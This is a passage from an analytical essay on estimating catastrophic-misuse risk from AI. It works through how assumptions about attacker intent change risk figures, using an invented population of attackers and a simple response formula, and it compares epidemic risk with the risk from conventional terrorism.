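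OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for dangerous capabilities, defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Righetti argues that his AI scenario meets this definition because it adds 12,000 expected deaths a year, which he values at about $100 billion. If intent had stayed fixed instead of doubling, the increase would have been roughly 6,500 deaths. That is still in the thousands, so the doubling affects the size of the estimate more than whether it meets the definition. However, the definition describes the harm itself, whereas Righetti's figure is an average that combines a small chance of millions of deaths in a given year with a much larger chance of none.

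In Amazon's trial with novices, the researchers specified the aim in more detail by choosing the weapon and the target themselves. A model could pass such a test and still lead many people to seek a weapon they would otherwise have ignored.

Google DeepMind comes closer to treating intent as variable. In its 2025 safety paper, Shah and colleagues say that greater destructive potential raises the incentive to attack. In the choice model, this applies only to attackers who value the extra destruction. The claim is therefore plausible for a minority of attackers, but it does not indicate how large that minority is.

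### An example with 1,000 attackers

An invented example shows how much the assumption can matter. Suppose 5 of 1,000 would-be attackers choose a hard weapon and the rest choose simple ones. Each attempt with the hard weapon has a 1 percent chance of success without AI and a 3 percent chance with it.

| What happens | Attackers choosing the hard weapon | Chance of success | Expected successes |
|---|---|---|---|
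| No AI | 5 | 1% | 0.05 |
| AI, aims fixed | 5 | 3% | 0.15 |
| AI, ten others switch | 15 | 3% | 0.45 |
| AI, ten less able people switch | 5 and 10 | 3% and 1.5% | 0.30 |
| AI, half of the original five return to simple attacks | 2.5 on average | 3% | 0.075 |

If attackers' aims stay fixed, AI triples the expected number of successes. If ten more people switch to the hard weapon, the number rises ninefold, or sixfold if those ten succeed only half as often as the original five. In the last row, AI improves simple attacks so much that half of the original five switch to them, and expected successes rise by only 50 percent. An estimate that assumes fixed intent can therefore be too low or too high.

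The ten people who switch no longer carry out simple attacks. If each of those attacks would have killed two people on average, the switch prevents 20 expected deaths. It also adds 0.30 expected successes with the hard weapon, assuming the ten are as able as the original five. Expected deaths therefore rise only if a successful attack with the hard weapon kills more than about 67 people on average. A chemical attack that killed 13 people, as Aum's did on the Tokyo subway, would be well below that threshold, and an epidemic that killed 10,000 would be far above it.

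### Whether to let intent vary

The main argument for holding intent fixed is that nobody has measured how AI affects real attackers' aims, so a precise figure for new attackers would make a guess look like a measurement. Because risk estimates multiply intent by ability, overestimating intent would also exaggerate the effect of every improvement in ability.

Holding attackers' aims fixed also makes AI models easier to compare. If one model raises the chance of success from 1 to 3 percent and another raises it from 1 to 2 percent, the first leads to 1.5 times as many successes on average, whether there are 5 attackers or 500. If evaluators added guesses about how many people each model would attract, the comparison could depend on those guesses. A famous but weaker model might attract more attackers than an obscure, stronger one, and a developer couldn't find that out from a laboratory test.

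But leaving intent unchanged is also a guess, because it assumes that AI has no effect on intent. The guess is harmless when ranking two models for the same attacker, but it matters more when a company or government uses the result to decide how much risk to accept, because total risk depends on how many people attempt an attack.

One way to let intent vary is to make attempts depend on the chance of success:

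attempts with AI = attempts without AI × (chance with AI / chance without AI)^k

k measures how strongly attackers respond. If k is 0, intent is fixed, and if k is 1, tripling the chance of success triples the number of attempts, as when the five attackers in the example become fifteen. A negative k means people move away from the hard weapon. For STEM graduates, Righetti's doubling corresponds to a k of about 0.3, since he assumed their chance of success in the laboratory would rise elevenfold.

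With his central values and the same k for all three groups, the yearly chance of an epidemic with AI is about 0.7 percent if k is 0, 1.8 percent if k is 0.5 and 5.3 percent if k is 1. Nobody knows which value is right, but giving a range shows how much the estimate depends on k.

The formula uses the real chance of success, but attackers respond to the chance they perceive. It also assumes they respond smoothly, though some may switch suddenly. The experiment with harmless projects could at least give a rough value of k for ordinary people.

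A more complete estimate would give a population of attackers several possible attacks and let AI change the appeal of each. It could then subtract the simple attacks that people abandon and separate new attackers from those who switch methods, but it would need many more guesses than Righetti's model does. For now, it seems sensible to assume fixed intent when comparing models and to include a range of attacker responses when estimating total risk. Forecasters could help by predicting attempts and success separately, both with and without a given AI capability.

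### Whether conventional attacks deserve more attention

Assumptions about intent also affect which attacks developers worry about. Critics such as Juelich want more attention paid to the ordinary help that violent groups already get from AI, which can cause harm even if the groups' ambitions don't change.

The invented population supports these critics' argument well. Suppose AI makes simple attacks 10 percent deadlier, raising the average from 2 deaths to 2.2. With aims fixed, the 995 simple attackers would kill 199 more people. AI would also add 0.10 expected successes with the hard weapon, so each success would have to kill about 2,000 people to add as many deaths. If ten attackers switched to the hard weapon and succeeded at the same rate as the original five, each success would have to kill only about 540, even after subtracting the deaths their simple attacks would have caused.

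The usual reply is about severity. Righetti concentrates on viruses that can spread because an epidemic could kill hundreds of thousands or millions of people, and hardly any other attack by a few people could kill as many. His AI scenario adds 12,000 expected deaths a year, more than twice the number of people terrorists killed worldwide in 2025. Deaths from conventional terrorism would have to more than triple to add as many.

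That comparison depends heavily on his figures for intent. If only one in a billion people without a PhD would try each year, and AI doubled that rate, it would add roughly 2,000 expected deaths. A rise of just over a third in conventional terrorism would do the same harm. People could therefore rank the two threats differently even if they agreed about what AI can do.

Severity is also a much better argument for concentrating on epidemics than on CBRN weapons in general. Righetti cites a count of only nine deaths from bioterrorist attacks between 1970 and 2019. He estimates that attacks with biological agents that don't spread between people would cause over 1,000 expected deaths a year only if they happened more than ten times a year and killed more than 100 people each time. He makes an exception for anthrax released over a city from the air, but thinks this would probably require a group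 with more resources than a lone actor. Most chemical attacks are also closer in scale to bombings than to epidemics.

Experience won't settle the dispute quickly. Even if the yearly chance of an epidemic were as high as in Righetti's AI scenario, the chance of going ten years without one would be about 90 percent. During those ten years, conventional attacks would cause all the visible harm, but the severity argument could still be right.

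Developers' safeguards don't clearly separate the two kinds of threat either. In Tech Against Terrorism's benchmark, models refused requests about explosives much more often than requests about improvised chemical weapons. Any new demand for harder weapons is also most likely to come from conventional attackers. A company that looks only for questions about pathogens might notice a man after he had switched to them, but miss his earlier conversation about planning a knife attack.
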